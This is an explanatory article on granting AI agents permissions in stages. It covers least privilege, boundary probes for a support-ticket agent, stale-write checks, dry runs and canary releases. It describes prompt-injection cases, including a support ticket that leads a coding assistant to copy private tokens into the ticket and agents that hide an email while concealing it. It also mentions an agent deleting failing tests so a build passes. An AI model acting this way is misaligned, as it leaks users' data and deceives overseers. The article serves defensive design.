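# Starting AI agents with minimal actions before granting wider permissions

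## Agents, permissions and least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task over several steps by choosing actions and carrying them out with tools. A tool is any function outside the model that the model can call, such as a database search, a file edit or a request to a billing system. Whoever deploys an agent can grant its permissions all at once or in steps. In the stepwise approach, the agent starts with one small action, such as a connection check, a single read or one logged write, and gets wider permissions only after that action has shown that the limits around it work. This approach builds on the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule from the 1970s that a program or person should have only the permissions needed for the current job.

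### How a tool call reaches a real system

The model only produces text. A host program gives it a list of tools with their descriptions. To use a tool, the model writes a structured call with the tool's name and arguments. The host executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, places the security decision at the moment of the call, because that is when a plan in text affects something outside the model.

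The billing system can't verify a call from its text alone, so the call includes a credential, which is a token, key or password that carries a set of permissions. The receiving service uses the credential to check who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may perform the requested operation (authorization). A permission allows an operation on a named resource, such as reading one code repository. The service doesn't check the agent's instructions. If the prompt restricts the agent to summarising bug reports but the token also permits deletion, a deletion call will succeed, whether the model misunderstood its task, made a mistake or followed a stranger's instructions.

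*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an example from GitHub, the code-hosting service. A user connects a coding assistant with an older type of access token that covers whole repositories. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools. The rest of this access remains available to anyone who can influence the model, including strangers who write issues on a public repository. They can plant text that the model follows as if it were an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Microsoft's security guidance of July 2026 warns against relying on prompts, or on the belief that "the agent will only do X", in place of hard authorization boundaries.

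An agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen through the permissions and credentials within its reach, which is often more than its list of permissions suggests. A tool server may hold a powerful token of its own. A program with wide rights may use them on behalf of a caller who has none, a failure security engineers call the confused deputy. Authority also grows when permissions combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes agents that cannot open sensitive data themselves but can approve someone else's access to it, and agents that write where another agent reads. The paper presents a formal model with an illustrative example, so it does not show how common such combinations are, but it does explain why reviewing permissions one at a time can miss them.

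### The principles of 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after someone misuses a privilege.

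Fail-safe defaults, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, matters as much as least privilege for anyone who wants to grant permissions in steps. The system starts by allowing no access, then lists the conditions under which access is permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends to fail by refusing a legitimate request, and the person who made it soon complains. A mechanism that lists forbidden actions tends to fail by allowing something it should have refused, which may go unnoticed as long as everyone behaves normally.

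The other is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder were therefore wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, which may be out of date if someone has changed the permissions. Granting permissions in stages requires both principles. If access is allowed by default, a small first grant doesn't restrict the agent, and if the system checks authority only at login, a successful check doesn't show that the agent still has permission by its fiftieth call.

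They offered the principles as warnings, so that a design that broke one would get a careful review. They found it relatively easy to describe a fixed set of permissions. The hardest part was changing permissions while programs run, at the programs' own request, which adds much of the complexity. For example, someone who withdraws access in the middle of a job can either let the job finish, which may leak data, or stop it, which may ruin the work. This difficulty is central to managing permissions for general-purpose agents.

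### Why agents are hard to fit

A payroll program does much the same thing every month, so an administrator can work out in advance what access it needs. A coding assistant takes requests in ordinary language, and its needs change from one request to the next. In the GitHub example, the first task is to summarise issues, the second is to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the third may involve a different repository. Needs can also change within a task, because the cause of the failure may lie somewhere nobody mentioned. A single grant that covers all of this will give the assistant more access than any one task requires.

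Even a known action can be hard to classify beforehand. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) argues that a terminal command's meaning depends on its arguments, the state of the system and its actual effects. For example, the same command can clear a temporary folder or a home directory.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) observes that organisations settled for permissions by role (everyone in accounts gets the accounts bundle) because nobody could re-issue a human employee's permissions for each task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute a permission set when the work is assigned, which removes much of the reason for assigning permissions by role. This helps less with needs that appear only after the work has begun, and Parkinson and colleagues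 note that estimates of the permissions a task needs can be too narrow as well as too broad.

A fair score for an agent defence has to count both the unneeded calls it allows and the required calls it blocks. *Ajar* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, measures the two separately. Over-privilege leakage is the share of unneeded calls that the defence allows, with each call weighted by potential harm. The weights run from 1, for a reversible read or draft that affects nobody else, to 27, for an irreversible action that affects a third party or moves money, so allowing one needless payment counts as much as allowing 27 needless reads. Under-provision is the share of required calls that the defence blocks. A defence that refuses everything gets a perfect leakage score but completes no work.

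### How much permission goes unused

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures to show how rarely organisations achieve least privilege: cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of about 447,000 GitHub workflows had too many. Both figures match their original sources, but they measure different things and neither is about AI agents.

The 1% comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which drew on more than 500 risk assessments across Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. The accounts belong to both people and software, with ten software accounts for every human one. More than 60% of the accounts had used no permissions in the previous 90 days, so part of the gap between permissions granted and permissions used comes from abandoned accounts that an administrator could delete. More than half were "super admins" with access to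 everything. The three clouds together offer over 40,000 permissions, and an account that holds all of them will use a tiny percentage however busy it is. The report doesn't give the period over which the 1% was measured, and it ends by inviting readers to try a Microsoft product for closing the gap.

The neighbouring editions give similar figures. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that, across more than 150 organisations, over 90% of accounts used less than 5% of the permissions they held. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put use at 2% of 51,000 permissions, based on 2023 data on 209 million accounts. The populations and permission counts changed too much between editions for the rise from 1% to 2% to indicate progress. It seems safe to believe that most cloud permissions go unused, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

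The GitHub figure has a clearer method. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, analysed 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a script that builds, tests or releases code automatically after an event such as a proposed change. The researchers reasoned that most workflows need to read the code and publish the result but don't need to change the code itself, and they counted a workflow as over-privileged if it had read-write access to the repository where read-only would do. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, even those triggered by a comment. The 99.8% therefore largely reflects how few people changed that default. This may be the more useful finding for staging, since it suggests that an agent will probably still have its initial permissions a year later.

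Researchers have begun to measure over-privilege in agents themselves. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages that third parties write to extend what an agent can do, and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590 of them, or just under 10%. The most common pattern, found in about 45% of the affected skills, was collecting or passing on more data than the user's task required. The 10% figure does not show that agents are less over-privileged than cloud accounts, because *SkillScope* looked at actions beyond the task, while Microsoft counted permissions that nobody used.

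### Trimming a broad grant or growing a small one

An operator can find the right permissions for an agent by starting broad, logging what the agent uses and removing the rest, or by starting narrow and adding permissions as the work requires them.

Granting broad permissions first and trimming them later keeps the work moving, and the usage log shows which permissions real tasks use. Microsoft recommends this approach for existing cloud accounts, combined with on-demand approval for the riskiest permissions. However, everything stays exposed while the log builds up. The log will also miss a permission needed only for a yearly recovery job, and if an injected instruction made the agent read private files, that access will look necessary. Most importantly, someone has to come back and remove the excess permissions. Microsoft's guidance for agents describes teams that grant an administrator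 role to get a pilot going and never revisit it once the workflow "works".

Starting an agent with few permissions limits exposure but causes more interruptions. A refusal partway through can leave a job half done, and if each extension needs an approval prompt (a request that a person allow a specific action), the work has to wait for that person. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such prompts. Nearly all the requests may have been sensible, in which case the prompts mostly caused delay, or people may have stopped reading the prompts, which would then have given little protection. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which.

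Permissions that start small also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the fix requires. Temporary access becomes permanent in practice if it has no expiry date.

Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, tries to keep an agent's initial permissions narrow while making extensions easy to grant and reverse. The agent has a small baseline of permissions for when no task has called for more. Anything above that is a lease that expires, sooner for stronger permissions. In their example, read leases last 60 minutes and write leases last 20. Each lease draws on a budget at a rate that depends on the permission's power and the context. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3, and a multiplier rises as the session approaches a forbidden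 combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel. The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The agent cannot obtain the third, however much of the budget remains.

For the build repair, reading the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository opens an outside channel. An agent that takes both permissions at the start and holds them for 20 minutes spends 240 units. An agent that reads for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for six minutes and gives both permissions back, spends 93 units. This total includes a surcharge for repeated requests, which raises the rate for reading and writing to 14 units a minute. The second agent also holds write access for less than a third of the time. These numbers come from a short simulation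 with parameters that the researchers chose for illustration, and they don't show whether real agents would respond to such prices.

On balance, the 1975 argument about mistakes favours starting with narrow permissions wherever an unneeded one could do lasting harm. A missing permission is noticed quickly because the agent is refused and someone complains, but an excess permission can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Starting with broad permissions and removing those that logs show are unused is easier to defend when the extra permissions allow only harmless reads, or when an existing system cannot stop while someone works out what it needs. Even then, Parkinson and colleagues observe that repeated use of a permission is evidence that the work needs it, but not that holding it permanently is safe.

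### Testing the boundary and testing the agent

Each expansion of an agent's permissions raises two separate questions. The first is whether the boundary holds, meaning whether the systems outside the model block actions the agent isn't authorized to take.

Ordinary work is poor evidence that an agent's permissions are limited as intended. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that errors which open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access. If an agent runs for a month on a supposedly read-only token and never tries to write, the month provides no information about whether the token is read-only. Somebody has to attempt a write and see it fail. This attempt is a probe, the smallest action that tests one fact about a boundary. A probe can be an action that ought to fail, as in the sequence a customer-support agent might go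 through on its first day.

The result of a probe does not depend on the model's character. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however skilled it is at evasion, and that this should remain true as agents grow more capable. The claim is sound for the credential in question, but when a write is refused through one tool, a second tool server may still hold a token with wider permissions. Parkinson and colleagues make their guarantees conditional on every route passing through the component that issues credentials, and call this their most demanding assumption.

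The second question is whether the agent behaves well inside the boundary. An agent with permission to write to only one repository can still delete the failing tests so that the build passes, and access checks won't block this because the permission allows it. The relevant evidence is the logged history of the agent's actions and their outcomes. This evidence accumulates slowly and can suggest an answer but not prove it, since the next task may be of a new kind or expose the agent to hostile text. A refused write adds no evidence about the agent's behavior, because the access check would have refused it whether the agent was careful or careless.

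## The first actions of a customer-support agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to sort its incoming support tickets. The agent will read each new ticket, set its priority and later write notes for the human staff. It doesn't need to see billing records and should never delete a ticket. The ticket system in this example behaves the way Zendesk, a customer-support software company, documents its own. On the first day, the operator, who is responsible for the deployment, uses the agent's credential to send a short series of requests that target made-up records. The agent gets no real work that day.

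### An identity and a connection

The agent first needs its own account. If it used an employee's login, the ticket system would give it that employee's permissions and record its actions under that employee's name. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a separate identity and short-lived credentials limited to one task and one service. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* gives a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes, and the operator in the example chooses 15.

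To check that a 15-minute credential expires on time, the operator has to use it once while it is valid, wait until the 15 minutes have passed, and send the same request again, which should fail. The operator must send the old credential directly, because a host program may renew credentials automatically and the second request would then succeed with a new one. This test doesn't cover tasks that are already running. OpenAI points out that revoking a credential doesn't stop a task already underway, and that ending a task may leave its credential valid elsewhere.

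The connection check queries the ticket system for the account that the credential belongs to. A correct response shows that the network route works and that the system recognises the agent, but not what the agent is permitted to do. A public status page would respond even without a valid credential, so the operator repeats the request with one character of the credential changed to confirm that the system rejects it.

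The later steps depend on testing the credential that the agent will actually use. A token the operator creates by hand may have different permissions from one the production system issues, even if both have the same label. The production system should therefore issue the test credential, to the same account with the same role. Test environments also have different limits. A standard Zendesk account allows 100 ticket updates a minute in production but only 20 in a sandbox, a copy of the system for testing, so a burst of 50 updates that fails in the sandbox would succeed in production.

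### A ticket the agent may read and a bill it may not

The operator creates a ticket from an invented customer, puts an unusual phrase in it, and uses the agent's credential to request the ticket by number. If the phrase comes back, the credential gives access to that ticket. The operator still doesn't know how many other tickets the credential gives access to.

A list of tickets is harder to interpret. When a user with restricted access asks Zendesk for all tickets, the reply contains only the tickets that user may see, so an empty list might mean that permissions filtered everything out or that there were no tickets. Some lists also lag, usually by less than 90 seconds, so a new ticket may be missing even if the user is allowed to see it. To test the filter, the operator creates one ticket inside the agent's queue and another outside it, waits a few minutes, and checks that only the first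 appears.

Next the operator requests an invented billing record, which the billing system must refuse to return. The billing system in this example uses the same status codes that Zendesk documents. A 403 means that the account lacks permission, a 429 means that it has exceeded a usage limit, and a 503 can mean a database timeout or an outage. Only the 403 is evidence that permissions blocked the request, since an outage would also have stopped an authorised user. A "not found" reply is ambiguous because the operator may have mistyped the number.

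A billing clerk can determine why the agent's request failed by requesting the same record at about the same time. If the clerk gets the record and the agent gets a 403, the record exists, the system is running, and the difference is in their permissions. This proves only that the agent's credential cannot read one record by one route. The same information may be available elsewhere, such as in an invoice that a customer attached to a ticket.

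### A write and its reversal

The agent's first write changes the invented ticket's priority from normal to high. A public comment would be a poor choice because the customer would see it. Adding a tag could erase the existing ones, because by default the new list of tags replaces the old one. Zendesk emails the people copied on a ticket when someone updates it, even if the change is internal, so the operator leaves the copy list empty.

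The response to the write includes a record of the change, but the operator should still read the ticket again with a different credential and compare every field with an earlier copy. Zendesk used to return a success code for some updates that had collided with others, and announced that from May 2025 these would return a conflict error instead of the "previously inaccurate 200 OK". If the intended change is the only difference between the two copies, the write reached the ticket and changed nothing else on it.

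The operator then looks for the change in the ticket system's audit log. An entry under the agent's own account confirms that the separate identity works and that somebody could later trace the change. The host program's log is weaker evidence because it may show only that the program sent a request, not what happened to the ticket. OpenAI recommends records that link the person who started the task, the agent, the action and its effect.

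Finally, the operator sets the priority back to normal and reads the ticket again. This proves that the field is reversible, but the effects of the change may not be. Zendesk runs a company's business rules every time someone updates a ticket, so a change to high priority might send a message to a manager, and changing it back won't recall the message. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents in general. Software can roll back a local edit, but it can only try to compensate for a message that has left the system. The operator should check which rules the test triggered before calling the write harmless.

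### A deletion that must fail

Zendesk restricts ticket deletion to administrators and staff with a specific permission. The operator sends a request to delete the test ticket, expects a 403 error, and reads the ticket to confirm it is still there. If the deletion succeeds, the company loses only a test record.

The confirmation is needed because a service can carry out a request and then fail to send the reply. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control layer between agents and company systems, includes this case among its twelve boundary tests. In the test, a mock service makes a change once and returns a 503 error. The control layer records the outcome as "Unknown" and refuses a second attempt, even under a different request number. A deletion that times out needs the same treatment, and the operator cannot count it as blocked until someone has checked whether the ticket still exists.

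Even if Zendesk refuses an agent's request to delete a ticket, the agent can try other ways to remove it. One request deletes many tickets at once. Another marks a ticket as spam and suspends the customer who sent it. Zendesk's documentation lists the spam request as available to staff in general and doesn't mention the permission to delete. The operator should test both requests with invented tickets and customers.

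### Pairing each success with a refusal

Testing the limits of a support agent's permissions requires at least one allowed action that succeeds and one forbidden action that fails. If the operator tested only forbidden actions, an expired credential would pass because the system would refuse everything, while testing only allowed actions would miss a credential with full administrator access. If the agent can read a ticket but can't delete it, the operator can find the limit more precisely by testing actions between those two, such as changing the ticket's priority or assignee.

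*Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents a system that works out an agent's permissions from the user's written task. With precisely worded tasks, the system allowed all 100 legitimate runs and blocked all 634 calls that fell outside the task, including transfers with a changed amount or recipient. The allowed runs matter because a system that blocked everything would also have stopped those 634 calls. The precise wording helped too, since 29 vaguer task descriptions led to requests for the user's approval.

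The operator should send the forbidden requests, preferably with a script. An agent told to delete a ticket might decline, and then no request reaches the boundary. If the system refuses a request, the agent might also try something else that the operator hasn't prepared for. *KedgeFlow* avoids both problems by replacing the compromised agent with a program that always sends the harmful request. A script also keeps deliberate violations out of the history that people will later use to judge the agent's behaviour, as long as the operator labels the script's entries in the log.

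The script has to use the agent's credential, or it will test the operator's access instead. It should send each forbidden request twice, once through the agent's usual tools and once directly to the ticket system. If only the request through the tools fails, the restriction is in the agent's host program, and anyone who obtains the credential can get around it.

### Widening one limit at a time

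Once the probes have given the right results, the operator lets the agent do a small amount of real work. The agent may set the priority of tickets in the password-reset queue to normal or high, for up to 20 tickets an hour. This permission has five limits, which the operator can widen separately. Each time the operator widens one, they add a new test request that must still fail.

| Limit | First grant | One step wider | Must still fail |
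|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Set priority | Add internal notes | Send a public reply |
| Resource | Password-reset queue | Add the delivery queue | Change a ticket in the complaints queue |
| Argument values | Normal or high | Add low | Set priority to urgent |
| Volume | 20 tickets an hour | 50 tickets an hour | Change a 51st ticket within the hour |
| Duration | 15-minute credential | 60-minute credential | Use the credential after 61 minutes |

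If the operator adds permissions one at a time and something goes wrong, they know which permission to examine first. Adding five permissions separately takes longer than adding them all at once, though, and they can still cause problems in combination. After each addition, the operator should therefore repeat all the earlier refusal tests and test the new permission together with the old ones.

Limits on argument values can restrict an operation without removing it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and checks the contents of each call. An agent with permission to fetch web pages, for instance, cannot fetch any while the list of approved addresses is empty.

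The same gateway limits volume by counting calls to each tool within fixed periods. It doesn't count calls it refuses, so an attacker can't use up the allowance with them. With a limit of 20 an hour, an agent could still make 20 changes just before eleven o'clock and another 20 just after. Bulk updates weaken the limit even more, because Zendesk accepts up to 100 tickets in each one, so 20 calls could change 2,000 tickets. The operator should either count tickets instead of calls or block bulk updates.

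AWS warns against adding permissions whenever an agent hits an access error. The agent may need the permission, or it may have attempted something outside its job, and someone has to find out which before granting it. AWS also recommends setting a ceiling on the agent's permissions that stays in force even if someone edits its ordinary permissions. In the example, the ceiling excludes billing records and deletion.

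OpenAI suggests that companies consider giving an agent more access as they gain evidence that its limits work. This evidence doesn't show whether the agent chooses sensible priorities. It can also become outdated, since an update to a read-only connector may add a write action. OpenAI recommends keeping such additions blocked until someone has reviewed them, and the operator could repeat the probes during that review.

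### Why reading is not harmless

The example starts with reads because they don't change the ticket. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) makes a limited case for letting an agent read freely. The researchers sorted 69 tools from a set of test environments by hand and found 44 that only read the user's own data. Their system lets calls to these tools through without its usual checks, which reduces false alarms. They argue that a malicious read does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something, and the system still checks those steps. They kept the checks on a tool that fetches web pages, because the address in the request can carry data out.

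Surapani and colleagues, by contrast, say that even low-risk reads need authorization. The case for unchecked reads depends on checking every way that data can leave, and some are easy to overlook, such as the agent's answer to a customer. OpenAI mentions that an agent running on a company's own machine may also send the documents it reads to an outside model provider.

Support tickets are especially risky for an agent to read because any customer can write one. The programmer Willison (2025), in *6th July 2025*, discusses a demonstration by the security team General Analysis using Supabase, a database service. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, and the assistant connects to the database with access that bypasses the usual restrictions on rows. One ticket contains instructions to read access tokens from a private table and copy them into the ticket as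 a new message, where the attacker can see them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes the same scenario. Willison notes that read-only access would remove this way of getting the data out, because the assistant could not write to the ticket, but he still considers the remaining risk enormous.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models by planting instructions in emails, web pages, code and other outside text. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant marked an email about an important contract deadline as read and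 left it out of its summary.

The attackers could see the conversation so far and knew the exact action they were trying to cause, advantages they would often lack in practice. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Still, an attacker can send a support desk many tickets. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 tickets would produce one success on average. The competition also suggests that an operator shouldn't rely on the agent's own report to learn whether it stayed within its limits.

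Checking each call separately may not be enough, even without an attacker. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage, reads a log containing a secret key, and posts a summary of the log to the team's chat. Each step is reasonable, but together they can disclose the key. The researchers built 45 workflows around similar risks. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 before the harm occurred, while the researchers' own system stopped all 45. They designed both the system and the comparison, so the result needs an independent test.

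OpenAI offers three concepts for estimating what an agent could do. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or send data to. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

In the ticket example, the reachable surface includes the text of every ticket in the password-reset queue, the priority field and any outside address the agent can contact. The agent's worst completed write is 20 wrong priorities in an hour. Its worst completed read could be much more serious if a customer has put a password or medical details in a ticket. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval for each reply limits what the agent sends that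 way, but it doesn't undo what the agent has read or block other ways of sending data out. The three concepts help organise a review rather than produce a score, and they show why the operator should limit the agent to one queue, hide fields it doesn't need and block outside addresses before it reads its first real ticket.

### When a read goes out of date

Reading a ticket can also cause trouble if the information is out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose the agent later gets permission to close tickets. It reads a ticket at 10:00 and decides that the problem is solved. At 10:01 the customer writes that the fix didn't work, and at 10:02 the agent closes the ticket. Its permissions allowed both actions. According to Zendesk, a colleague, an outside service, an app or an automatic rule can also change a ticket while someone is working on it.

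A conditional write guards against this. The database makes the change only if a stated condition is still true, and it checks the condition and makes the change in a single step. The condition is often that the record's version number, which goes up with every change, is the same as when the agent read it. If the agent read version 17 and the ticket is now at version 18, the write fails. Zendesk offers a similar protection, in which the update includes the last-changed time from the sender's copy of the ticket.

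However, version numbers cause unnecessary refusals, because a colleague's routine note raises the number just as the customer's complaint does. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a test system called ShiftGuard. For each of sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role, they created changes that made the pending action unsafe and matching changes that left it safe. They ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and timed each change to arrive at the worst moment, between the check and the write. They tested each method on 3,520 scripted decisions, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change.

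| Method | Unsafe writes (all decisions) | Writes blocked after a harmless change | Safe completions (all decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write as a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Block if anything in the system changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Block if this record's version changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Block if a required fact is no longer true | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

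Checking a record before writing to it was no better than not checking, because the test was timed so that the record always changed between the check and the write. When other programs changed records at their own pace, the same method made unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. The last method avoided unsafe writes without blocking any harmless changes, and took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. Its safe completions include cases in which another program had already produced the right result.

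Zheng and colleagues also stored 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models and replayed them against each method. With the version check, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model supplied the version number, but none did when the host program recorded the number at the time of the read. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. If a model has seen version 17 but gives 18, and a harmful change has just raised the record to 18, the check passes. The host program should therefore keep the number and attach it to the write itself.

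Checking the required facts works only if someone has listed them all. The researchers tried five hazards that weren't on their lists, such as an expired approval, and this method let all five through. The version check stopped three but missed two in which the important change was in another table. For a support agent, the equivalent might be a legal hold that the company records outside the ticket system. In one of these cases, adding the missing fact to the check failed when the deletion and the other change overlapped. The researchers fixed it by making both wait for the same lock.

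How much an agent is told about a refusal affects whether it tries again. In 1,839 cases where any retry would have been unsafe, models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the record's version had changed and were shown a copy that might be outdated. Showing them the current record reduced this to 26.6%. Also telling them that a required condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. The models were small and ran on local machines, and Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the percentages don't predict how often a support agent would make these mistakes.

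Before letting the agent close real tickets, the operator can use an invented ticket to test for stale writes, which are changes based on outdated information. A script reads the ticket with the agent's credential, a colleague adds a customer complaint, and the script then tries to close the ticket without rereading it. The ticket system should refuse. The colleague then removes the reason to keep the ticket open, and the script should be able to close it after reading it again.

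## Dry runs and staged releases in software operations

The probes in the support-agent example resemble two established practices in software operations, the work of keeping programs and machines running. In a dry run, a system processes a request as usual but reports the changes it would make instead of making them. In a canary release, engineers give a change to a small share of machines or users and extend it to the rest only if no problems appear.

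### Terraform's plan and apply

HashiCorp's Terraform manages cloud infrastructure from text files. An engineer lists the servers, databases and access roles that should exist, and Terraform creates, changes or deletes resources until the cloud account matches. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan command reads the current state of the real objects, compares it with the files and lists the changes that would make the objects match the files. The apply command makes those changes. If the list shows that a small edit would replace a whole database, the engineer can stop before running apply.

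A plan can go out of date, like the support agent's ticket, if someone changes the cloud account before the engineer applies it. HashiCorp advises teams to check the final plan again just before applying it. Engineers can save time by skipping the step that reads the real objects, but the plan may then be incomplete or wrong. Some details don't exist until the real run, so nobody can review them beforehand. In one HashiCorp tutorial, for example, the plan lists a storage bucket's name as "known after apply".

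An engineer can save a Terraform plan to a file and pass that file to the apply command. Terraform then makes only the changes listed in the file, so a reviewer can check that same list beforehand. The file needs protection because it stores any passwords or other sensitive values in plain text.

Planning mostly involves reading, so a successful plan doesn't show that the credential can make the changes. Classmethod's *Recovered from remote state after Terraform apply failed midway* (2026) describes an engineer who used a restricted account to create an access role and some stored files. The plan succeeded, but the apply step stopped partway because the account lacked a permission. Terraform did not remove the resources it had already created, so the engineer had to work out what existed, add the missing permission and run the command again.

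After an interrupted run, even a clean plan may omit changes that are still needed. In a forum post titled *Replace_triggered_by behavior after terraform failure*, a user describes a run that should have updated one resource and then replaced another that depended on it. A usage limit stopped the run after the update, and the next plan no longer listed the replacement. This is one user's report, but it suggests checking both the real resources and the next plan after a failed run.

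Because planning and applying are separate steps, an operator can give an agent a read-only credential for preparing plans and keep the credential needed to apply them in a separate program.

### Kubernetes' server-side dry run

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines. Users send requests to a central server, which checks and stores a description of what should run. Other components then act on that description. Under *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for Kubernetes' dry run, the server fills in default values, validates the request and applies the organisation's own rules as usual, then returns the result without storing it. A dry run that tries to create something that already exists gets the same error as a real request.

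There is also a client-side dry run, which only prints what the user's computer would send. It can't show whether the server would refuse the request, because the request never reaches it.

A server-side dry run processes a request normally except that it doesn't store the result, so it also tests the caller's permission. The support-agent operator had to send a real deletion request and risk losing a test ticket. A Kubernetes operator can send the deletion as a dry run, and nothing is deleted even if the server unexpectedly accepts it. However, the dry run requires the same permission as the real deletion, so an agent that can preview a deletion can also carry it out unless a separate rule blocks the real request.

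Organisations can connect their own programs to the server to check or modify requests, and some of these programs change other systems as they run. According to Kubernetes (2019), the server processes a dry run only if every connected program declares that it has no side effects during dry runs. The server relies on these declarations, so a program with an incorrect declaration could still change something during a dry run.

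The dry run also leaves out values that a real request would generate, such as a unique identifier. More importantly, it doesn't start the program, so it can't show that the program crashes on launch or uses too much memory. Engineers need to run the change in a real environment to find that out.

### Choosing and judging a canary

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running large services, defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The part with the change is called the canary, and the rest is the control.

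The canary has to handle enough requests, of enough kinds, to represent the whole service. A few requests may be enough for a service that does one simple thing but not for one whose users do many different things. A canary run on a quiet night may also miss performance faults, which often appear only under heavy load.

Comparing a service before and after a change is risky because conditions differ between a Monday and a weekend even if the software stays the same. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for the open-source release tool Spinnaker, recommends running the old version on a new group of machines that matches the canary (the group running the new version) in size, start time and traffic. The software version is then the main difference between the groups.

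Google's automated service, described in *canary analysis* (2018), tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. Google's workbook also recommends fixed targets, because a bad canary can overload a shared database and slow down both the canary and the control, so that comparing them shows no difference.

For a website, Google suggests watching failed requests and response times, and no more than about a dozen measures in total. Too many measures produce false alarms, and operators may start ignoring the process. Errors per hour is also an unsuitable measure for a 30-minute canary, because it includes errors from before the release.

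If the canary's error rate is too far above the control's, the release tool should pause and roll back the change or call an engineer. If the rates are similar, the release can continue to a larger group. Google recommends looking for crashes and failed requests in the first small stage and leaving subtler measures for later stages, which have more traffic.

### The arithmetic of exposure

Google's workbook gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If engineers give it 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01), compared with 20% if they release it to everyone.

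Suppose the service handles 100,000 requests an hour and engineers take 30 minutes to notice the fault and reverse the change. A full release would cause 10,000 failures in that time, while the canary would cause 500. The canary's failures would put the overall failure rate at 1%, which could look like ordinary background errors, so engineers have to measure the canary separately to see its 20% failure rate.

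Now suppose the fault affects only one request in 10,000. The canary handles 2,500 requests in 30 minutes, so the expected number of failures is 0.25, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.0001)^2500, or about 78%. Engineers would then probably release the change to everyone, and about ten requests an hour would fail. A larger or longer canary is more likely to catch the fault but exposes more users to it. The calculation assumes the fault occurs at random. If it affects only customers with a certain type of account and the canary group includes none of them, it will never appear there.

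### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Part of the sensor in its Falcon software runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike changes the sensor's code through software releases but also sends out detection rules as data, which lets it respond to new attacks faster.

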